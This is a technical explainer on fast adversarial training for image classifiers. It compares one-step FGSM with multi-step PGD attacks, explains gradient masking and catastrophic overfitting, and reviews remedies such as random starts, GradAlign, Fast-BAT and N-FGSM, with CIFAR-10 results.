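# Cheap imitation of multi-step adversarial training: one attack step in place of several

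## What multi-step adversarial training does and what it costs

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier resistant to inputs that someone has altered to fool it. At every training step, an attack algorithm alters the current batch of inputs to raise the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The standard attack builds each alteration in several small steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Fast adversarial training is a line of research into getting the same resistance from a one-step attack.

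### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it differs very little from one the model classifies correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can store, and GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, put it in a different class.

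Their explanation is that tiny changes add up. If a unit multiplies n inputs by n weights of average magnitude m and sums the results, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 inputs.

The perturbation budget ε is the most that any input coordinate may change. Formally, it bounds the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the size of its largest entry. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where ε is usually 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255 in each colour channel. The budget is a conventional, rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". A model that withstands every change within it may still fail on a rotated image or on a larger change to a few pixels.

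### A maximum inside a minimum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimize the average worst-case loss over the data. For an input x with label y, the worst-case loss is the highest loss L that any perturbation δ within the budget can produce. The inner maximization is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs.

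Training on the attack's output lowers the worst-case loss only under certain conditions. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst-case input is a descent direction for the whole objective. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions exactly, and attacks find the maximum only approximately, so Mądry and colleagues turned to experiments and found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. The argument still depends on the attack getting close to the maximum, and this condition applies to every method that reduces the attack's computation. If the attack falls far short, training lowers the loss at the points the attack reaches, but the worst case can stay as bad as before.

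### One step and many steps

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, once, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

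This is exactly the worst perturbation in the box for logistic regression, which is linear apart from its final squashing function. For a deep network it is a guess that treats the loss as linear all the way to the edge of the budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking K smaller steps of size α and computing a fresh gradient before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big), \qquad t = 0,\dots,K-1$$

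If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, Π clips it back to the edge of the budget. The starting point x⁰ is usually the original image plus random noise within the budget. PGD-K is the attack with K steps.

A single pixel can show how a multi-step attack differs from FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Suppose a pixel has the value 120, so that it may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and the random start puts it at 121. If the gradient is positive for the first four steps, the pixel rises to 123, 125 and 127, and then to 128, because 129 would exceed the budget and is clipped. The other pixels have moved too, and because the loss depends on all of them jointly, the gradient at this pixel may now be negative. The last three steps would then lower it to 126, 124 and 122. FGSM computes only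 the first gradient, so it would have moved the pixel to 128 and left it there. If the gradient stays positive throughout, both attacks finish at 128, and the six extra gradients don't change this pixel's final value.

Seven steps of PGD may be enough, even for a maximisation over thousands of coordinates. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, although the final points lay far apart. They took these results as evidence that PGD comes about as close to the maximum as any gradient-based method will, but allowed that such methods could miss isolated points with much higher loss.

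### Counting the cost

Training compute is naturally measured in forward-backward passes, each of which runs a batch through the network and then computes derivatives back through it. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that an attack with K steps adds K more, for a total of K+1.

| Training on | Passes for the attack | Passes for the weights | Total |
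|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM examples | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-7 examples | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD-10 examples | 10 | 1 | 11 |

By this count, PGD-10 training therefore takes 5.5 times as much computation as FGSM training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, say that PGD training often takes an order of magnitude more computation than either standard or FGSM training, but at ten steps the count supports this only for standard training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that PGD-7 training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, a small dataset, takes about four days on one Titan X graphics card. Only training needs the extra computation, and the finished model classifies an image with the usual amount.

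The measured difference in training time is smaller than pass counts suggest. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that PGD training on CIFAR-10 took roughly three and a half times as long as FGSM training. Counting passes would give a ratio of 4 for seven attack steps and 5.5 for ten, though the comparison is loose because the paper's text does not state the number of steps. Part of any run goes on work that the attack leaves unchanged, such as loading and augmenting images, applying the weight update and checking the model on validation data. Passes also differ in how much computation they need. A weight update needs derivatives for the activations and the weights, whereas an attack step needs only the chain of derivatives back to the input, so well-written code skips the weight derivatives. If the forward run, the activation derivatives and the weight derivatives each count as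 one unit of work, an attack pass takes two units and an update pass takes three. PGD-10 then takes 23 units against 5 for FGSM, a ratio of 4.6.

### Why the cheap attack lost the first round

The one-step attack, FGSM, is the older of the two. Before 2014 researchers found adversarial examples with a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow to make training on them practical, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM partly to solve this problem. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with half the loss on clean images and half on FGSM examples. With an attack budget of a quarter of the pixel range, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the test used the same attack as the training.

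*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs far larger than CIFAR-10, and tested against both single-step and iterative attacks. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. At a budget of 8, the trained network classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack, almost as many as without any attack. Under the iterative version of the same attack, it classified 3.0% correctly, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. With plain FGSM, accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect the paper calls label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, which is so regular that the network can infer the label from it.

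*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained the larger failure. When a one-step attack's output replaces the inner maximum, two very different kinds of model can score well in training. The loss may be low everywhere within the budget, or the loss surface may bend so sharply around each training image that a single gradient leads the attack to a harmless point. Tramèr and colleagues found that Kurakin and colleagues' network was the second kind. The cosine between its one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02, against 0.13 for a normally trained network of the same design. The loss had not gone flat near the images, since the gradients were larger on average than before, but they pointed the wrong way.

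This state is called gradient masking. The gradients are a poor guide for the attack, so the model appears robust when tested with weak attacks but is not. In single-step training, gradient masking often develops suddenly, in a collapse called catastrophic overfitting.

Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure in their own FGSM-trained networks at large budgets, which had no robustness to PGD. Their PGD-trained network kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, well below the 95.2% it reaches with normal training. The robustness was modest, but it held up under later testing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one in part. PGD training was one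 of the two that did not rely on masked gradients, and it has been the reference method ever since. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still states the same min-max objective and names multi-step PGD as the typical way to approximate the inner maximization, though its own experiments use a variant that needs less computation.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a named attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations, because an attack can miss adversarial examples. The PGD-trained network above scored 56.1% under FGSM, and the stronger attacks PGD-7 and PGD-20 lowered this to 50.0% and 45.8%.

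Researchers who choose and tune their own test attack can easily overestimate their model's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removes that choice with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

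AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the PGD variant that maximises the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% under the full set of AutoAttack attacks. Croce and Hein suggest that some failures of this kind occur because, when a model assigns almost all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to step in.

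AutoAttack is slow, so people mostly run it once, on the finished model. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of gradient masking that are quicker to check: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it, or random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.

One further technique affects nearly every recent comparison. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, a running (exponential moving) average, abbreviated EMA, which the training code updates after every step:

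$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

People test and deploy the averaged copy. With the decay τ = 0.9995 that Pan and Yao use, it reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five passes through CIFAR-10 at their batch size. Averaging needs no additional gradients. In their experiments, PGD training scored 44.33% under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.49% with it, so a single-step method that uses averaging can appear to beat a multi-step baseline that does not.

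### Can one gradient do the work of several?

The early failures suggest that one attack step can't replace several, but two observations suggest that it sometimes can. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets FGSM ends up close to where PGD does, and judged it a reasonable attack to train against. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked both attacks while a wide residual network trained on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, and found that even at a budget of 8/255, FGSM raised the loss about as far as PGD did early in training. The gap between the attacks grew later, once the gradients had become masked, but it stayed small throughout training in a network trained on PGD examples.

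A single gradient can be nearly as good as several for some models and at some stages of training, but FGSM training itself undermines the conditions that make this possible. *Fast is better than free* (2020) revived the subject by reporting that FGSM training with a random start could match PGD training on CIFAR-10, with each epoch taking as much compute as two ordinary ones. The open question is whether training can keep the loss surface in a state where one gradient suffices, for the whole run and at the budgets people care about, without using up the passes it saves.

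## When one attack step can replace several

A single attack step can replace several when the gradient changes little between the original image and the edge of the perturbation budget.

### If the loss is linear

Write g for the input gradient at the original image and gᵢ for its entry at pixel i. If the gradient is constant within the budget, a perturbation δ raises the loss by exactly g·δ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Each pixel contributes its own term, so the best choice for each is to move by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

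$$\delta^{*}=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad L(x+\delta^{*})-L(x)=\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

This point is a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, and FGSM reaches it in one step. PGD computes the same signs at every step, so it reaches the same corner and stays there if its steps add up to enough distance.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion base their analysis in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) on this condition, which they call local linearity. They measure it with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget around it. The alignment is 1 when the loss is linear and close to 0 when the two gradients are almost at right angles.

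FGSM trains only on corners, but training on corners can work well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed PGD-10 training so that every perturbation ended at a corner too. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave a robust accuracy of 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0.00% for FGSM training. The extra gradients in PGD-10 therefore help by finding the right corner.

### What curvature can change

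The losses of real networks bend. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the bending: its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient at pixel i changes as pixel j moves. To second order, the gain in loss is

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

No entry of δ exceeds ε in size, so each product δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ is at most ε²|Hᵢⱼ|, and the curvature term obeys

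$$\Big|\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta\Big|\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{2}\sum_{i,j}|H_{ij}|$$

Curvature can lower FGSM's gain by at most this bound and raise another perturbation's gain by at most the same amount, so FGSM falls short of the true maximum by at most twice the bound.

The linear gain grows in proportion to ε and the bound in proportion to ε², so doubling the budget doubles the possible error relative to the gain. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison of six training methods, from plain FGSM to PGD-10. The methods did almost equally well at budgets up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but their results diverged at larger budgets.

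The bound is very loose for a real image. A CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million Hessian entries, and the bound assumes that their contributions all have the same sign. The formula is also only a rough guide for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. The class scores of such a network are piecewise linear, and much of the bending happens at the joins between pieces, where second derivatives don't exist. Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed experimentally that the linear approximation still gets worse in these networks as perturbations get longer.

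### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image with two pixels and a budget of 1. Let g = (1, 0.2), and let H be zero except for −0.5 in its two off-diagonal entries. The gain in loss is then

$$G(\delta)=\delta_1+0.2\,\delta_2-0.5\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

and the gradient at a perturbed point is (1 − 0.5δ₂, 0.2 − 0.5δ₁). Pixel 1 has a strong gradient and pixel 2 a weak one.

FGSM raises both pixels by 1 and gains 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. PGD starts from the original image and takes steps of 0.25, as follows.

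| Step | Gradient before the step | Perturbation after it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.269 |
| 2 | (0.875, 0.075) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.475 |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.05) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.706 |
| 4 | (0.875, −0.175) | (1, 0) | 1.000 |
| 5 | (1, −0.3) | (1, −0.25) | 1.075 |
| 6 | (1.125, −0.3) | (1, −0.5) | 1.150 |
| 7 | (1.25, −0.3) | (1, −0.75) | 1.225 |
| 8 | (1.375, −0.3) | (1, −1) | 1.300 |

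After two steps, pixel 1 has moved far enough to make the gradient at pixel 2 negative, and PGD reverses pixel 2. The gain is 1.0 after four steps and 1.3 after eight. A gain of 1.3 is the maximum, because G is linear in each pixel separately and so peaks at a corner, and the other three corners give 0.7, −0.3 and −1.7. If H were zero, both attacks would end at (1, 1) with a gain of 1.2. The bound on the curvature term is 0.5 here, which equals the difference between the gain of 1.2 that the linear formula predicts for FGSM and its actual gain of 0.7.

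One extra gradient gives much of the improvement, since two steps of 0.5 also end at (1, 0). The total distance the steps can cover also matters. Four steps of 0.25 add up to exactly the budget, so a pixel that first moves in the wrong direction can't reach the opposite limit. Mądry and colleagues use seven steps of 2 for a budget of 8, which leaves some room to reverse direction.

The fault in the FGSM step is its direction, and a shorter step would not have helped. Along the diagonal, where both pixels move by α, the gain is 1.2α − 0.5α², which is still rising at α = 1. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) derives the best length for a sign step from the same quadratic expansion, and its formula gives 1.2 here, which exceeds the budget. With a larger budget, the length would go wrong too. A full step of more than 2.4 would make the loss lower than on the original image, so the network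 would be training on an "attack" that made its task easier.

### Weak coordinates flip first

In the quadratic model, the gradient at pixel i after a perturbation is gᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ. The added sum can't exceed ε Σⱼ|Hᵢⱼ| in size, so the sign at pixel i is safe everywhere within the budget if

$$|g_i|>\varepsilon\sum_j|H_{ij}|$$

If every pixel passes this test, FGSM finds the exact maximum even though the loss is curved. A linear loss is sufficient but not necessary, because FGSM only requires that the gradient's signs stay the same. In the example, pixel 2 fails because 0.2 is less than 0.5. With any budget below 0.4, it would pass and FGSM would be exact. When curvature is similar across pixels, those with the weakest gradients fail first as the budget grows.

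Moving a pixel with a small gradient the wrong way can weaken an attack more than the pixel's share of the linear gain suggests. Pixel 2 contributes only 0.2 of the 1.2, but moving it the wrong way reduces the total gain by 0.6, because its position also changes how much moving pixel 1 adds. FGSM is prone to this mistake because it moves every pixel by the same amount, however small the gradient.

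*ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) found signs of the same weakness in a real network. The researchers trained on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks and compared the perturbations for the same batch from one epoch to the next. The difference jumped when the network lost its robustness. When they set the smallest 35% of gradient entries to zero, the jump disappeared. They call entries fragile if they change sign within the budget. They say these entries are generally small, but see no reason to think that every small entry is fragile. Several attacks that need little compute shrink or drop such coordinates.

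Gradient alignment can miss these sign flips because the largest gradient entries dominate the cosine. At (0.5, 0.5) in the example, the cosine with the original gradient is still 0.97, although the sign at pixel 2 has changed. Low alignment is good evidence that one step will fail, but one step may still fail when alignment is high.

How well one step works also depends on the shape of the budget. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of its largest entry, the best response to a linear loss is a step along the gradient itself, which barely moves the weak pixels. In the example, with a maximum length of 1, that step gains 0.92 out of a possible 1.04, whereas FGSM gains 0.7 out of a possible 1.3 in the box. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained networks this way on CIFAR-10 and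 on a subset of ImageNet. Their one-step networks were more accurate than seven-step ones against small perturbations and less accurate against large ones, as expected if the single step was a slightly weaker attack. They tested each network at its best epoch, so their results would not show a later collapse.

### Robust training straightens the loss, but not reliably

Robust networks tend to have a more linear loss, which helps single-step training. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around the data. As a result, simple attacks on an adversarially trained network work about as well as complex ones. So if a single-step attack is accurate enough to train a robust network, that training should help keep the loss linear enough for the attack to stay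 accurate.

Alignment is also high before training starts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18, a standard image network. For a one-layer convolutional network with random weights and very many filters and image patches, they proved that alignment is at least 0.5 at any budget and close to 1 at small ones. When they trained the ResNet-18 with FGSM at 8/255, the average PGD loss stayed within 5% of the FGSM loss for more than twenty epochs. Then alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and robustness collapsed with it.

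The argument is circular, and the training objective does nothing to hold the circle together. The worst-case loss is the loss at the FGSM point plus whatever FGSM misses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)=L(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})+\text{gap}$$

FGSM training lowers the first term and ignores the gap, so it can end in gradient masking.

The two-pixel example shows how training can end up there. If the −0.5 in H becomes −c, where training can change c, FGSM still goes to (1, 1). The gain there is 1.2 − c, while the gain at (1, −1) is 0.8 + c. Raising c from 0 to 0.2 lowers the worst case from 1.2 to 1.0. Beyond 0.2, the FGSM gain keeps falling at the same rate, but the worst case rises. At c = 1.2, the FGSM gain is zero and the true maximum is 2.0. Training against an attack that found the corner with the larger gain would stop raising c at 0.2. Training could also lower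 the FGSM loss by shrinking the gradient, which would protect against every attack, but the objective doesn't favour this over adding curvature.

Tramèr and colleagues saw a symptom of this when they made FGSM examples against their single-step-trained networks. Even undefended networks classified those examples easily. Training had weakened the attack itself, rather than only teaching the networks to resist particular examples. Tramèr and colleagues expected this outcome in highly expressive model families, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced it in a one-layer network with four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplified tiny amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss.

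### Which problem single-step training solves

A sign step doesn't reliably solve the inner maximisation. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses bi-level optimisation to explain what problem the step does solve. In bi-level optimisation, an upper-level objective depends on the solution of a lower-level problem. Here the upper level trains the weights and the lower level chooses the perturbation. Unlike in the min-max formulation, the two levels may have different objectives.

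The procedure they analyse starts from a random perturbation z, takes a sign step of size α and clips the result to the budget. With s for the sign of the input gradient at x + z, this is the exact solution of

$$\delta^{*}(\theta)=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[(\delta-z)\cdot s-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\delta-z\|_2^2\Big]$$

Each pixel can be solved separately, and setting its derivative to zero gives δᵢ = zᵢ + αsᵢ. If that value is outside the budget, the best allowed value is the nearest edge, which is the value clipping gives. The problem replaces the loss with a linear function whose slope is +1 or −1 at almost every pixel, so the weak pixel in the example, with a true slope of 0.2, counts as much as the strong one. The quadratic term only limits the distance from z and contains no information about the loss's real curvature.

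Training then has to lower the loss at δ*(θ), which itself depends on the weights. By the chain rule, the full derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^{*})+\Big(\frac{d\delta^{*}}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\delta^{*})$$

Ordinary FGSM training uses only the part of the gradient that treats the perturbation as fixed. It omits the term containing dδ*/dθ, the implicit gradient, which measures how the attack's output changes with the weights. Zhang and colleagues show that this omission seems justified because the implicit gradient is zero almost everywhere, since z doesn't depend on the weights and the sign function is flat except at zero. But the attack's output still jumps during training whenever an entry of the input gradient changes sign, and the derivative doesn't capture these jumps.

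PGD training omits the same term, but this does less harm. At an exact maximum, a pixel inside the budget has zero gradient, and a pixel held at the edge generally stays there when the weights change slightly, so the omitted term vanishes, as in Danskin's theorem. The term matters to the extent that the attack misses the maximum.

Golgooni and colleagues also attribute the collapse in robustness to gradient entries near zero. The derivative of the sign function is infinite at zero, and they argue that this produces sudden, very large weight updates. In their measurements, the weights did change sharply in the epoch when robustness collapsed. Their derivation is less convincing than the measurements, because the infinite factor is in a term that FGSM training omits from its weight updates.

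Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, also take a bi-level view but attribute catastrophic overfitting to the combination of one large attack step and alternating updates. Once an attack fails, the weights train on useless examples, which makes the loss surface even worse for the next attack. PGD-10 training alternates in the same way and usually avoids catastrophic overfitting, so alternation can't be the whole cause.

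### Putting the missing term back

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Fast-BAT, replaces the sign of the gradient by the gradient itself. The perturbation becomes

$$\delta^{*}(\theta)=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(z+\tfrac1\lambda\nabla_\delta L(\theta,x+z,y)\Big)$$

where 1/λ is the step size. This output shifts gradually with the weights, so the implicit gradient is no longer zero. To compute it cheaply, the method assumes that the loss has no second derivatives with respect to the input. Clipped pixels then drop out, and every other pixel contributes 1/λ times the derivative of its input gradient with respect to the weights.

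When the attack's objective is simply to raise the training loss, the extra term has a plain meaning. It is the weight gradient of

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_{i\ \text{not clipped}}\big(\nabla_\delta L\big)_i^2$$

so the update also shrinks the input gradient at pixels that still have room to move. Zhang and colleagues present Fast-BAT as working without an explicit robustness regulariser, but this term behaves much like one. The method also still leans on linearity. It corrects for the attack's response to the weights while assuming away the curvature in the input that makes a single step inaccurate.

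They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 variant for 20 epochs in each of ten runs per method. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget used in training.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% |
| The same with GradAlign | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% |
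| PGD-2 | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% |

Fast-BAT has the best robust accuracy at both budgets, and at 16/255 it avoids the heavy loss of clean accuracy seen with the other two single-step methods. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the missing term, because the method also drops the sign function and chooses z with an extra gradient step. However, Zhang and colleagues report that a suitable weight on that term helps to prevent the collapse.

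Fast-BAT is considerably slower than FGSM with a random start, taking 61.4 seconds per epoch against 23.1. That is 2.7 times as long, which by the pass count is enough time for four steps of PGD. The PGD-2 baseline may also have been weak. Under a 50-step PGD attack it scored 44.62%, slightly below random-start FGSM, while Fast-BAT scored 48.83%. Golgooni and colleagues, who trained the same kind of network for 30 epochs, got 48.43% from PGD-2, more than three points above random-start FGSM. On those figures, a second ordinary attack step does nearly as well as the bi-level correction.

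## The basic single-step procedure: random start, step size and clipping

Plain FGSM training collapses at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. The simplest fix is to add random noise to each image before computing the attack gradient, which needs no extra passes through the network.

### The training loop

Each update has six steps:

1. Take a batch of images x with their labels y.
2. For every pixel, draw a random number uniformly between −k and k. Together these numbers form the starting perturbation z.
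3. Run the network on x + z and compute the input gradient.
4. Add α times the sign of that gradient to z. The result is the perturbation δ.
5. Optionally, clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
6. Run the network on x + δ, compute the weight gradients and update the weights.

Steps 3 and 6 take one forward-backward pass each, so an update needs two passes, the same number as in plain FGSM training. The noise size k, the step size α and the clipping in step 5 are open choices. Plain FGSM training uses no noise and a step size of ε.

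In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues tried a random start that moved each pixel by either plus or minus ε/2. They then took a step of ε/2, so every pixel ended up either unchanged or at the edge of the budget. They reported no improvement over plain FGSM.

### Noise across the whole budget

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter drew the noise from the entire budget (k = ε), used a step of 1.25ε and clipped the result. They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 30 epochs and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

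| Start | Step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 training, 40 epochs | several | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Adding the random start raised robustness from zero to 44%. In a finer sweep, robustness increased with step size up to 10/255, but models trained with steps above 11/255 had none. The collapsed run with the longest step had the highest clean accuracy in the table, so clean accuracy can't be used to detect a collapse.

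Wong and colleagues could preserve some robustness in a failing run by stopping it early. At the end of each epoch, they attacked one training batch with five-step PGD and watched for a sudden drop in accuracy. Stopping before the drop gave plain FGSM training 38.86% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

The paper's main claim is that this training is as effective as PGD training. That is true in comparison with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published for a different network under a weaker attack. The single-step method scores 4.6 percentage points lower than PGD-7 training with the same network and training tricks.

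Single-step training does produce real robustness, at least on an easy dataset. Wong and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, for which a solver can determine exactly whether any allowed change to an image alters the prediction. At a budget of 0.1 of the pixel range, the solver verified that no allowed change altered the prediction for 96.8% of test images with the single-step network and 96.7% with a PGD-trained one. Gradient masking can't explain this result, because the solver doesn't rely on gradients.

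The recipe is still a standard baseline. Teymourian and colleagues describe it in 2026 with the same noise and the same 10/255 step.

### Where the speed came from

Wong and colleagues' paper became known for training a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, when earlier PGD training took more than 80 hours. Most of that saving came from two techniques borrowed from a competition for fast ordinary training, rather than from the attack. One is a learning rate that rises steadily and then falls back to zero, which cuts the number of epochs, and the other is arithmetic at reduced numerical precision. Wong and colleagues then measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on one graphics card.

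| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| PGD-7 with the fast techniques | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Random-start FGSM with the fast techniques | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

The techniques and the change of network together made PGD training about 284 times faster. Replacing PGD with a single step made training only a further 2.8 times faster. Each epoch was 4.1 times faster, which almost exactly matches the ratio of passes needed for seven attack steps and for one, but the single-step method needed 1.5 times as many epochs.

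On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four GPUs for 15 epochs, using smaller images early in training. Training took 12.1 hours at each perturbation budget. The network reached 43.43% robust and 60.90% clean accuracy at 2/255, and 30.18% and 55.45% at 4/255. Free adversarial training, an earlier method that saves compute by using each backward pass for both the attack and the weight update, reached similar robust accuracy in 52.2 hours, with clean accuracy three to five points higher. Reduced precision alone would have cut its time to 38.8 hours. The paper has no PGD-trained ImageNet model for comparison.

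### How large the perturbations are

Clipping makes the average perturbation smaller than the budget. Take a pixel with a positive gradient, and assume that the noise doesn't affect the gradient's sign. The pixel starts at z, somewhere between −ε and ε, and moves up by α. If α is between ε and 2ε, a share α/(2ε) of such pixels overshoot, and clipping puts them at ε. The others end up spread evenly between α − ε and ε, with a mean of α/2. A negative gradient gives the mirror image, so the mean absolute perturbation is

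$$\mathbb{E}|\delta|=\frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\cdot\varepsilon+\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\Big)\frac{\alpha}{2}=\alpha-\frac{\alpha^2}{4\varepsilon}$$

With the recommended step of 1.25ε, 62.5% of pixels end at the edge of the allowed range, and the others have an average perturbation of 0.625ε. The overall average is 0.859ε, or 6.9/255 when the budget is 8/255, which is 14% less than in plain FGSM. If the loss were exactly linear, the attack's increase in loss would also be 14% below the maximum.

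With a random start and a step of ε, the mean size of the perturbation per pixel is 0.75ε after clipping. With a step of 2ε, the step size at which training collapsed, every pixel reaches the edge of the allowed range wherever it started, so the mean is back at ε.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured size by the root mean square instead, which gives large entries more weight. Their formula gives a size of 0.89ε, or 7.1/255, for the recommended step.

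### More noise and no clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, changed all three settings. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise from twice the budget (k = 2ε), takes a step of ε and doesn't clip. Perturbations can therefore reach 3ε, although the model only has to withstand changes up to ε.

They regard the noise as data augmentation, like a random crop or flip. Augmentation changes the image before the attack begins, so the attack should start from the noisy image and have its full budget there. Clipping around the clean image undoes part of the step, and more of it when the noise is larger. In their measurements at 8/255, clipping lowered robust accuracy, more so with larger noise. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) also treats the noise as part of the image. Its method came from an attempt to simplify GradAlign, the penalty on low gradient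 alignment.

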